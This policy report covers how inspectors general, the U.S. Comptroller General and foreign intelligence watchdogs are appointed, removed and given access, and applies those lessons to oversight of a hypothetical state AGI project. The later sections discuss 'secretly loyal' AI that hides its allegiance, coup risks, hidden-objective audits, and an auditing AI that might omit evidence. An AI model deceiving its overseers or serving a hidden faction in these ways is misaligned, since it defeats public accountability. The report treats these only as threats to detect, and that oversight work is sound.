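The rule does not help IGs in intelligence agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appear on the same statutory list, but each has a single director, who can remove the IG after 30 days' notice. The defense secretary can also stop inquiries by those two IGs and by the IGs at the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office to protect vital national security interests.

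### The Comptroller General

The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and has about 3,000 employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people to the president when the post falls vacant. The president nominates someone, and the Senate votes. The term is 15 years and cannot be renewed, so the Comptroller General has no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment.

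The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General. FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 703* allows removal only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress. Congress can pass the resolution only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The resolution then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

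This security limits what the office may do. A 1985 law on the budget deficit let the Comptroller General, then Charles Bowsher, work out spending cuts that the president had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down that role by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the laws, except by impeachment, because the officer would then answer to Congress. In dissent, Justice Byron White thought the danger was imaginary, since Congress could not remove Bowsher without the president's agreement or a supermajority.

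*Bowsher* left GAO free to audit, report and advise. Its limits would barely restrict an IG-like office in the legislative branch, since IGs cannot give orders either. The limits matter more for GAO's power to sue the executive branch for withholding money that Congress has appropriated. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO, under an acting head, has found repeated violations by the Trump administration but has not sued. If it did, government lawyers could argue that suing to enforce the law is an executive power that Congress's agent may not hold.

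### A president's man at Congress's auditor?

On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to be the next Comptroller General. The budget office has repeatedly fought with GAO over withheld money. Ueland also knows Congress well because he ran the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee.

Senator Gary Peters complained that Republicans had skipped the commission (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). He said the commission had done its work three times before, and each time the president had chosen someone with support from both parties. A Senate committee aide also said the GAO nomination had bypassed the process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). The notice of a November 19 hearing at first listed only "a nominee" for the job (Senate Committee on Homeland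 Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026, *Nominations*).

By December 1 the committee had advanced Ueland's nomination, but the full Senate had not yet voted. Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of a group vote on many nominees.

If the Senate confirms Ueland before Democrats take control in January, he could serve until late 2041. The new majority could not remove him merely for being too close to the president. It could remove him for a listed cause, with either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, or through impeachment, with a conviction by two-thirds of the Senate. Strong protection against removal makes a bad appointment much more harmful, and a commission that only recommends names cannot prevent one.

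### What GAO cannot see

GAO has long struggled to audit the intelligence agencies. It stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because it could not get enough access to do useful work. The CIA has since maintained that overseeing intelligence is a job for the intelligence committees, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view in 1988. GAO believes its general audit powers cover these agencies, but it cannot legally sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

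In 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to consult the Comptroller General and write rules on GAO's access to information. The DNI's 2011 directive presumes that agencies will cooperate, but it generally denies GAO the information it would need to review "core" intelligence work, including collection operations, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding. GAO can study how spy agencies hire contractors, for example, but would struggle to examine a secret surveillance program. An IG has a far stronger legal right to see such a program, but is much easier to dismiss than the Comptroller General.

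### Four foreign intelligence watchdogs

Australia and New Zealand each have an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees surveillance by the intelligence services, the police and other public bodies, and leads a group of judges who must normally approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is a panel of four to seven members with its own staff. It can review national security work in any federal department, so it can follow a case from one agency to another.

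In the table, the Governor-General is the monarch's representative, who normally acts on the government's advice.

| Watchdog | Who appoints | Term | Removal | Access to secret material | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Postal Service IG | The Governors and postal commissioners | 7 years | For cause, with the agreement of 7 Governors and 3 commissioners | Postal records, but the Governors can stop work on intelligence and other sensitive subjects | The Governors and Congress |
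| US IGs under a board | The agency's board; at the Federal Reserve, its chair | Usually not fixed | For any reason, with two-thirds of the board and 30 days' notice to Congress | The agency's own records | The board and Congress |
| US Comptroller General | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a commission recommends names | 15 years, not renewable | Impeachment, or a joint resolution for listed causes after a chance for a hearing | Weak on core intelligence work | Congress |
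| Australia's Inspector-General | The Governor-General, after the prime minister consults the opposition leader | Up to 5 years, renewable | The Governor-General, for misbehavior, incapacity or a few other grounds such as bankruptcy; no vote in parliament | Can enter agencies' premises and compel documents and sworn testimony | Agency heads and ministers; parliament gets an annual report without the secrets |
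| New Zealand's Inspector-General | The Governor-General, on the recommendation of the House of Representatives | Up to 5 years, renewable | The Governor-General, after a vote of the House, for incapacity, bankruptcy, neglect of duty or misconduct | Both intelligence agencies' security records, systems and premises | The responsible minister and prime minister; publishes unclassified reports |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and three chief judges | 3 years, renewable | A vote of both houses; the prime minister alone in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence | All information needed for the work, including help with technical systems | The prime minister, who lays an annual report before Parliament and can leave out secrets |
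| Canada's review agency | The cabinet, after the prime minister consults party leaders in both houses | Up to 5 years, renewable | The cabinet, for cause | Everything except cabinet confidences, including legal advice | Ministers and the prime minister; Parliament gets an annual report |

Australia's Inspector-General is easier to remove than New Zealand's, because Australian ministers do not have to ask parliament. A dismissed Inspector-General could still ask a court to decide whether there had been any misbehavior.

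A parliamentary vote is also a weaker obstacle to removing a watchdog than an American might expect, because a prime minister usually has a majority in New Zealand's single chamber and in Britain's House of Commons, though often not in the House of Lords. The main protection is that ministers would have to defend the removal in public.

Governments can also remove a watchdog more quietly, by letting a short term run out or by abolishing the office. The first is a particular risk in Britain, where the term is three years, although the senior judges would have to recommend any replacement. Canada did the second in 2012, when Stephen Harper's government used a budget bill to abolish the inspector general for the domestic intelligence service. It gave the work to a separate review committee, saying this would save money.

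### Criticism without dismissal

In 2014 Cheryl Gwyn, New Zealand's Inspector-General, reported on a case that embarrassed both the domestic intelligence service and the prime minister's office. In 2011 the opposition leader, Phil Goff, had disputed the service's account of a briefing it gave him. The service then released records about the briefing to Cameron Slater, a blogger hostile to Goff's party. Gwyn found that the records gave an incomplete, inaccurate and misleading picture. She also found that someone in the prime minister's office had discussed the material with Slater.

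The service's new director apologized. Gwyn stayed in office until 2019, when she became a High Court judge. Her case is better evidence than Hull's, because her findings were public and damaging, and the government still kept her well beyond her first three-year term. Her case does not prove that the removal rule protected her, since the government might have kept her without it.

In Britain, Adrian Fulford, the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, concluded in 2019 that MI5, the domestic security service, had undoubtedly handled surveillance data unlawfully. He kept his post until he returned to being a full-time judge that October. Although he had a legal right to information, he learned of the problem only when MI5 told him in February 2019. Senior officials had by then known of serious risks for at least a year, during which his fellow judges had been approving warrants on the understanding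 that MI5 was handling the data properly.

### Protected but uninformed

New Zealand also has the clearest example of a protected watchdog who still lacked access. From 2013 to 2020, its signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, hosted a foreign partner's spying system that could support military operations. Brendan Horsley, Gwyn's successor, reported in March 2024 that the bureau had not told its minister or the Inspector-General's office about the system. The bureau's senior leaders also seem to have lost track of it. Gwyn was in office for much of that time, with secure tenure and a right to see the records, but she could not ask for records of a system she did not know existed. The NSA's IG was in the same position during the first ten months of STELLAR WIND.

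Canada's watchdog had trouble getting access even when it knew where to look. In its early annual reports, the review agency complained that it could not search the records of the country's signals intelligence agency itself. It had to rely on that agency's staff to find material, so it could not be sure it had seen everything. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), Christopher Fox, made the same complaint to Congress in 2026.

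### What could move to the United States?

Access rights would be the easiest protections to copy. Congress could give the ICIG direct access to agencies' systems, like the access New Zealand's Inspector-General has, and require agencies to provide technical help, as British law does. Neither change depends on a parliament or affects the president's power to dismiss anyone. Congress could also require agencies to give the ICIG a regularly updated list of all their programs, including those they run for foreign partners. There is no evidence from the four countries that such a list would be complete, but an agency that gave a false one would at least be clearly breaking the law.

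Congress could also copy a 2023 Australian rule that bars the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency from moving directly to the post of Inspector-General. A broader American version could require former aides to the DNI to wait several years, which would have excluded Fox. A written rule would make it harder for the Senate to confirm such nominees for party reasons.

The postal model would be harder to apply to the ICIG, but it is possible. Congress could create a board that appoints the ICIG and can remove them only for cause, by a fixed number of votes. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, acting together, as the head of a department, so a well-designed board could appoint an inferior officer. The president could probably dismiss the board's members but would need the Senate to confirm new ones. The arrangement would work badly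 if the members lacked security clearances, or if the president left so many seats empty that the board could not remove an IG who deserved it.

Congress cannot simply copy the removal votes used in New Zealand and Britain, because under *Bowsher* it cannot take part in removing an official who carries out the laws, except through impeachment. It could give itself such a vote over a watchdog in the legislative branch, but that office would have the same access problems as GAO.

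Britain's use of judges may be the most interesting option, but also the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Constitution allows Congress to let courts appoint inferior officers, and in *Morrison v. Olson* the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a prosecutor by judges. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Court also allowed federal judges to serve on a commission that writes sentencing guidelines. A judge who became an intelligence watchdog would keep a lifetime seat on the bench even if the president ended the second job, and so would have less to fear from issuing a critical report. But today's Court might not extend *Morrison*, and judges who spent years inspecting secret programs might later have to step aside from cases about those programs.

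## What would an inspector general need in a state AGI project?

A state AGI project is a program run or controlled by a government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The United States has not announced one. If it ran one, the inspector general (IG) with authority to examine it would depend on where the project sat in the government. That IG would need to inspect the AI itself as well as the project's records, because the records could be in order even if the AI served the wrong people.

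### What exists so far

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, but no public law has created one.

The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The first year's total was 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). So far it looks like a program for applying AI to science, largely with companies'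 help, and not an attempt to build AGI.

The "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy, and it is not building AGI either. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), leads the force, but it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force will commission a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and that it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

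Classified work with private companies has gone further. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. A month later Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It allows agencies to develop AI internally when security or mission needs make commercial products unsuitable. It also orders a plan for high-security computing centers, gives the Genesis Mission a national security role and provides for a classified annex within 90 days.

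An agency with enough money could therefore start a secret AI project under existing policy, without a new law. The directive holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, but its public text mentions neither IGs nor Congress.

### Which inspector general would be in charge?

| Where the project is | IG with jurisdiction | Who could halt or obstruct an inquiry | Who could file an urgent concern |
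|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | The department's IG | The energy secretary, by withholding certain nuclear and intelligence information | Staff of the department's intelligence office and employees of intelligence contractors |
| Pentagon, outside its intelligence agencies | The Pentagon's IG | The defense secretary, in sensitive areas | Staff on loan from an intelligence agency and employees of intelligence contractors |
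| National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA's and Pentagon's IGs, and the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) for the DNI's programs | The defense secretary; for an ICIG inquiry, the DNI | All staff and contractors' employees |
| CIA | The CIA's IG, and the ICIG for the DNI's programs | The CIA director; for an ICIG inquiry, the DNI | All staff and contractors' employees |
| White House | None | There would be no IG inquiry to halt | Staff on loan from an intelligence agency |
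| Private company | The IG of the agency that signed the contract | The agency's head, if the law gives that head such a power; the company could also fight a subpoena in court | The company's employees, if it is an intelligence contractor |

The Energy Department would give the IG the most freedom, because its secretary can withhold only certain kinds of information. But most of the project's scientists would not work for an intelligence agency or contractor, so they could not file an urgent concern. They could still complain to the department's IG, who could choose to send Congress a seven-day letter. Few people at the department seem to use the ICIG's hotline. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, the hotline received one complaint from the Energy Department and 111 from the DNI's office in the six months to March 2026.

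In an intelligence agency, by contrast, everyone working on the project could file an urgent concern, but the agency's head or the defense secretary could stop an inquiry.

Most urgent concerns must also involve an intelligence activity, and the project's work might not count as one. Building a model to analyze intercepted calls would probably count, but building one to design materials or run a factory might not, even if that model could later help someone seize power. Congress could fix both problems by letting anyone who works on the project file an urgent concern about it, whoever employs them.

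Even that would help less if AI did most of the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which analyzes how a small group could use AI to take over a country, points out that a project might develop weapons without any human workers who could blow the whistle. It suggests that AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. An AI cannot file an urgent concern under current law, but an IG could open an inquiry in response to such an alert. False alarms would be a problem, and the people running the project might be able to switch off the alerts.

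A state AGI project would be hardest to oversee if it were housed in the White House, which has no statutory IG. The Super Intelligence Force is a small example of this problem, with four leaders who come from the DNI's office, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. Each agency's IG can examine that agency's share of the work, but none clearly has authority over the whole task force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the force, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government about security breaches and other problems. The Pentagon's IG could probably check whether the warnings arrived, but not what the White House did with them.

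The same gap could exist in a project based at an agency. If White House officials gave the models their orders, the agency's IG might see the orders but have no authority to investigate the officials who gave them.

### When a company builds the AI

An IG can subpoena a company's records, including electronic data, but may have trouble using that power to examine the company's AI in operation. A copy of a model is of little use without powerful computers and people who know how to run it. The government's contract with the company should therefore give the IG access to the company's systems from the start.

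NSPM-11 also limits what a company can do if the government misuses its AI. The directive tells agencies to ensure that no vendor can, without government approval, disable or significantly alter a system that missions depend on. This rule is reasonable when a soldier is using the system in the middle of an operation, but Davidson and colleagues recommend that contracts for the most dangerous uses let both the company and the government veto a deployment. A company that cannot switch off its AI has lost one way to resist an unlawful order, which makes it more important that an IG can see how officials use the system.

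### What a paper audit would miss

Davidson and colleagues worry most about leaders who make an AI "secretly loyal". Such an AI would appear to serve the law and the public while working for one person or a small group. If it helped build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them. The analysis is hypothetical, although researchers have already built models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

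An IG who wanted to check for this would need to see at least five things:

- Training and access logs, including the training data, the code, and a history of who changed the code and when. Inserting a loyalty may require unusual code, which could be easier to find than the loyalty itself.
- The model specification, which describes how the developers want the AI to behave, and the system instructions, which are the standing orders the AI receives before a user types anything.
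- Test results, including the raw answers and any tests that the project failed or abandoned.
- Records of who can direct the models, how much computing power they use, and who has access to versions without guardrails, the training and filters that make an AI refuse harmful requests.
- The results of tests for hidden loyalties, and enough access for the IG's staff to run such tests themselves.

Suppose the specification requires the AI to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, and the AI passes every test. An official then adds a line to the system instructions telling it to treat the director's orders as already approved by lawyers. The specification and the test report would not show this change. To find it, the IG would have to compare the instructions in use with those in the test, and would need the access logs to learn who made it. The CIA IG's staff did the same kind of check when they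 compared the interrogation tapes with the written guidance.

Someone could also change the AI after it passed its tests. Davidson and colleagues propose that the project take a digital fingerprint of each model right after training. This is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. With a copy of the code, the IG could check whether the AI in use was the one that testers had examined. Developers update models frequently, so a mismatch would often be innocent. The check would also miss the loyalty if someone had inserted it during training.

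Access to the training data matters a lot when an inspector general (IG) is looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, in which teams of auditors examined a model that researchers had given a hidden objective. The teams with access to the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Only a few teams took part, and a project's leaders might hide a loyalty more skillfully than the researchers hid the objective. Still, an IG who could only chat with the AI would have a poor chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

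An inspector general could have trouble getting even a complete list of a project's models. When accountants audited the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for 2025, they could not find enough evidence to give an opinion on its accounts. The Intelligence Community's inspector general then recommended, among other things, that officials identify all the internal-use software ODNI owns. An agency that struggles to list its software may also lose track of experimental copies of an AI.

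### People, computers and borrowed tools

IG offices mostly employ auditors, investigators and lawyers. The ICIG's auditors have some experience with AI, and their work on how the DNI's office was adopting it led Congress to include several AI provisions in the intelligence law for 2026. But looking for a loyalty hidden in a new model is much harder than checking how an office uses AI, so the IG would need people who have trained large models themselves.

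Such people are expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit AI experts, and Congress could make sure that IG offices can use them too. A harder problem is that few organizations build the most advanced AI, so the IG's staff might hope to work for the project they were inspecting. The CIA's inspectors once had this conflict of interest. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but it would also deter some good candidates.

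The IG would need computers that the project does not control. If the project ran the IG's tests on its own machines, its managers could see what the IG was looking for, or supply a better-behaved version of the AI. But a second copy of the AI in the IG's office would give foreign spies another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

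A sealed section of a government data center might be the best compromise. The IG's staff would control the tests, and guards and network controls would stop anyone from taking the AI out. NSPM-11 already calls for a plan that covers high-security computing centers and a test range for national security AI, so Congress could reserve part of these facilities for IGs.

The IG could compare these results with tests from outside the project. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order encourages AI developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Early access could provide useful results on a company's commercial model, but a secret project might never release its models.

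The IG's staff would also need AI, because no team of people could read all the logs of a project with thousands of AI workers. The project would probably offer its own AI, which might be the best available. But if the project's models had a secret loyalty, the AI reading the logs could share it and leave out evidence of it. Davidson and colleagues consider a single national project's self-audits unreliable partly for this reason.

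Using another company's AI would reduce this risk, and NSPM-11's preference for several vendors would make that easier. The IG could also test the tools by hiding known problems in a set of logs and checking whether the AI reported them. But a rival's AI might be too weak to understand what a much more advanced system had done, and an AI that recognized which problems were planted could report only those. If the government merged the leading companies into one project, there might be no comparable AI left to use. Davidson and colleagues accept that a merger could slow a dangerous race and improve security, but they would avoid it unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

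### Lessons from Anthropic and OpenAI

Two private companies have recently given outsiders some of the access an IG would need. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

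In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| | Embedded evaluators | An IG in a state project |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | An agreement with the company | A law, though agencies can be slow to comply |
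| Access in practice | At Anthropic, similar to an employee's; at OpenAI, within an agreed scope | The ICIG relies on other agencies' staff to find most records outside the DNI's office |
| Who can cut the findings | The company can redact some material | The agency head can add comments but cannot alter the report to Congress |
| Who reads the findings | The public, after redactions | Congress; secrecy rules limit what the public sees |

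An IG has the stronger legal position, but METR's staff at Anthropic may have better everyday access than the ICIG has at the CIA. Congress could combine the two by placing some of the IG's staff inside the project, with their own accounts on its systems. The accounts should give them read-only access to everything, so that nobody could use them to tamper with a model.

For an earlier review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to point out where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. An IG could do the same in an unclassified report, so that members of Congress without access to the project would know which questions to ask those who have it.

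These private arrangements would not automatically cover a company's classified work. Evaluators would need security clearances and the government's permission to see it, and officials could classify the evaluators' findings. If the government took over a company's most advanced research, the evaluators might have to leave just as the work became most dangerous. Congress would then need an IG's staff ready to take their place.

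## How could a state AGI project's inspector general be shielded from dismissal?

Congress could protect the inspector general (IG) of a state AGI project by limiting the president's legal power to dismiss the IG, for example by requiring good cause, or by making dismissal ineffective as a way to silence the office. A president who fires an IG to hide a finding gains little if Congress already has the finding and the IG's deputy continues the inquiry. Since *Slaughter*, the second approach is also safer in court, because the president keeps the power to dismiss.

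Former IGs, legal scholars and members of Congress have published proposals for protecting IGs in general. The suggestions here for an AGI project, including the draft clauses, adapt those proposals and existing law.

### Requiring a cause

The most direct proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Our Watchdogs Act of 2025* (2025), which Gerald Connolly, a House Democrat, introduced in March 2025. It would let a president remove an IG only on listed grounds. Its sponsors' summary, House Oversight Democrats' *Protect Our Watchdogs Act*, gives neglect of duty and malfeasance as examples. But the bill would protect IGs appointed by the president, and courts would probably strike down a for-cause clause for them.

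Congress could instead let the head of the department running an AGI project appoint the IG and dismiss the IG only for cause. A secretary who wanted to remove the IG would have to state charges, and the IG could contest them before a judge. Current precedent supports this design, though the Supreme Court could change that.

Its main weakness is that the president can replace the secretary. A new secretary, or an acting one appointed overnight, might quickly find a "cause" to dismiss the IG. The secretary might also choose a timid IG, although input from the IGs' council would help a little. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that Tammy Hull, the Postal Service's IG, told a panel in September 2026 that the council still gives input on IGs whom agencies select, but no longer on presidential choices. Congress could require the secretary to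 choose from the council's list. However, a House committee approved a Republican bill in July 2026 that would abolish the council.

At the same panel, Mark Greenblatt, whom President Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's IG in 2025, pointed to an argument by the law professor Fernando Laguarda. Laguarda thinks the Supreme Court's protection of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could extend to IGs. That seems unlikely, because the Court relied on the central bank's particular history.

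### Letting a board or judges choose

A five-member board could appoint the project's IG. Its members would have security clearances and staggered terms, with no more than three from one party, and the board would need cause and four votes to dismiss the IG. The Congressional Research Service listed quorums and supermajority votes among the tools that Congress probably still has after *Slaughter*. Requiring a fixed number of votes, a rule borrowed from the Postal Service, would keep one loyal member of a nearly empty board from dismissing the IG alone.

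The president could still fill the board with allies over time, leave too many seats vacant for it to remove a bad IG, or claim the power to dismiss the IG directly.

Congress could have a panel of judges appoint the IG, as it once did with independent counsels, because judges would be harder to replace. But Goldsmith (2025) called the precedent for that arrangement "shriveled and maybe-dead". Deciding who should be able to dismiss such an IG is also hard. If the attorney general could do it for cause, the president could replace the attorney general with someone willing to dismiss the IG. If only the judges could, nobody in the executive branch would control an official inside its most secret program, and the Supreme Court would probably object.

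A narrower role for judges might survive. They could choose a temporary IG if the post had been empty for 60 days, and the president could end that appointment by getting a nominee confirmed. This would deal with long vacancies, which are common. According to *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026), by the government watchdog group CREW, 55 percent of the 38 presidentially appointed IG posts were vacant at the end of 2025. The number of vacancies was the same in July 2026.

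### A lawsuit worth winning

The judge in *Storch v. Hegseth* would not reinstate the dismissed IGs, partly because Trump could have lawfully removed them 30 days later. Congress could address this with a law that declares a dismissal without notice to have no effect, requires a hearing within three days, and gives a reinstated IG at least 90 days at work before a new notice period can begin. The IG could use that time to finish and deliver a sensitive report.

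The law should also name the court that would hear an IG's challenge to dismissal. Baker and colleagues described how the government argued before the Merit Systems Protection Board that the board had no jurisdiction over Mary Comans's dismissal, then argued that it did when she went to court. An IG appointed by a department head could lose months in the same way.

The 90-day period carries a serious legal risk because even the current 30-day rule is in doubt. Higher courts can also suspend a reinstatement within weeks. A trial judge ordered Rebecca Slaughter back to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, but the Supreme Court paused the order and later ruled against her.

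A lawsuit might achieve more if it didn't seek the IG's reinstatement. A judge could order the project to preserve the office's files, restore the deputy's access and let pending reports go to Congress, all without deciding whether the president may dismiss an IG. Congress could let the deputy sue, and also the intelligence committees, since a missing notice harms them most. Courts are often reluctant to settle disputes between the other two branches, so the deputy would probably be the safer plaintiff.

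### A deputy who takes over at once

Courts are more likely to uphold limits on who fills in after a dismissal than to uphold the notice rule. In support of such limits, Goldsmith quoted a 1994 Office of Legal Counsel opinion that a president may fill a post temporarily unless Congress forbids it.

The Congressional Research Service noted that an IG under the general law can already name in writing the official who takes over if the post becomes vacant. For an AGI project, Congress could require that person to be a career employee with at least two years in the office. It could also require the IG to name two alternates, in case the president dismissed the deputy too.

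The law on the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) needs two fixes. Its rules on acting IGs do not mention dismissal, so Congress should add the word. It also lets the president choose an acting ICIG from any IG's office. Goldsmith expected a president to have trouble finding a sympathetic candidate in those offices, but that has become easier. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026) reported that Trump was installing allies as IGs, including a former Republican congressman who had publicly praised him.

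Congress could require that any acting replacement for the project IG come from the IG's own office. The U.S. Code already has a similar rule for when the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community is on leave. The deputy takes over, and if the deputy cannot serve, the president must pick someone else from the office.

This works only if the office stays independent. The Congressional Research Service cited recent reporting that some IG offices now have political appointees in management, which used to be very unusual. A president could place an ally in management first and dismiss the IG later. Congress would also need stricter rules for choosing permanent IGs. ABC News' *Democratic senator's bill would prevent political appointees from serving as an IG* (2026) reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, proposed in January 2026 to bar presidents from nominating their own current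 or former political appointees.

A deputy with no access to the project could do very little. The current rule that keeps an IG at work during the notice period protects only one person, and a court might strike it down. Giving access to the whole office would be safer, because the deputy and any staff working inside the project would keep their accounts whatever happened to the IG. Officials could still shut them out by suspending their security clearances, since the ICIG's control over staff does not extend to every security decision. Congress could at least require the project to tell the intelligence committees about any suspension, and the reasons for it, on the same day.

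### Getting the findings out first

The general IG law requires a 15-day report on unfinished work, but the ICIG's statute does not. Congress could add a similar requirement that the open files themselves go to the intelligence committees. But a successor loyal to whoever dismissed the inspector general might leave out the most important file.

It would be better for the IG to deposit findings with the committees before any dismissal. A clause might read:

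> (a) On the first working day of each month, the Inspector General shall deliver to each intelligence committee, under seal, a list of open inquiries, all draft findings and the main evidence for them.
>
> (b) The chair, vice chair or ranking minority member of either committee may open the delivery if the President removes the Inspector General, places the Inspector General on leave or ends the Inspector General's access to the Project.
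>
> (c) No officer may delay, alter or withhold a delivery. The Director of National Intelligence may send comments separately.

The seal keeps incomplete accusations from circulating as if they were established facts. Because the senior member of either party could open the delivery, the president's allies on a committee could not keep it sealed. The IG would still send Congress ordinary reports and seven-day letters.

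### More than one watchdog

If two IGs could examine the project, dismissing one would not end oversight. Congress could add a special IG, a temporary office that investigates one subject across several agencies. The special IG for Afghanistan, for example, could examine reconstruction spending by any agency, while the Pentagon's IG could look only at the Pentagon's share. No special IG was operating in August 2026.

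Overlap protects against a single dismissal but not a mass one, as the evening of January 24, 2025, showed. A special IG can also come under the same pressure as any other. During Trump's first term, he asserted that he would stop the special IG for pandemic recovery from telling Congress about obstruction without "presidential supervision", according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*

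That article suggests moving all IGs into the legislative branch, on the model of GAO. It acknowledges that they could lose direct access to agencies' records, and that Congress might have to reduce their law enforcement powers. Losing access would be a serious drawback for oversight of an AGI project. Congress could instead keep the IG inside the project and add a small GAO team with clearances and its own read-only copy of the project's logs.

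The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, so this team would probably be the hardest part of the design to remove. It would need a new law giving it access to core intelligence work. It could only examine and report, and its value would depend on whether the Comptroller General wanted to confront the president.

### Money that stops

Greenblatt suggested automatically cutting an agency's budget when a president improperly fires its IG, but he immediately saw that a president who wanted to shrink the agency could use the firing as a "great backdoor way to do it".

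An AGI project is a better target for a funding threat than most agencies, because a president racing to build AGI would want its budget to continue. On a smaller scale, Congress once got the Commerce Department to hand records to its IG by putting the funding of the department's general counsel at risk, according to Just Security.

A clause for the project might read:

> (a) If the Project has gone 14 days in a row without a lawful Inspector General or acting Inspector General, it may not use money from any account to start training a new model or to give an existing model new uses.
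>
> (b) A person who holds either post in violation of this Act is not a lawful Inspector General or acting Inspector General.
>
> (c) The ban ends when a lawful Inspector General or acting Inspector General is at work with full access to the Project.
>
> (d) This section does not limit spending on guards, cybersecurity, pay, safety tests or shutting down a model.

The clause allows for an acting IG because so many posts are vacant. Without that allowance, the project could lose its funding when an IG retired, even if a good deputy had taken over.

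### The Friday-night test

Suppose the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) runs an AGI project, and Ellis, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), oversees it. Ellis has drafted a finding that someone changed the AI's standing instructions so that it treats the DNI's orders as already approved by lawyers. On Friday, June 4, 2027, the president dismisses Ellis by email, and the project cuts off Ellis's access. The president names a political ally, the IG of another department, as acting ICIG.

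The combined design in the table includes the deposits, the career deputy, protected staff access, the GAO team, the funding limit and the modest lawsuit. It has no for-cause clause, so it does not depend on a court upholding one.

| Time | Under current law | With the combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8 p.m. | The email breaks the law, because the committees got no notice or reasons; Ellis is out anyway | Ellis is out too, but senior committee members may now open the June 1 deposit |
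| 8:15 p.m. | Ellis's accounts and badge stop working, and the draft stays inside | Ellis's accounts stop, but the deputy's and staff's keep working |
| 9 p.m. | The deputy should run the office for at least 30 days, if the rules cover dismissals; the ally claims the post now | The deputy is in charge; the ally is ineligible, as an outsider to the office |
| Saturday | Ellis can call the committees, but has no files and risks an accusation of mishandling secrets | Senior committee members read the draft in a secure room; GAO's team checks the AI's current instructions |
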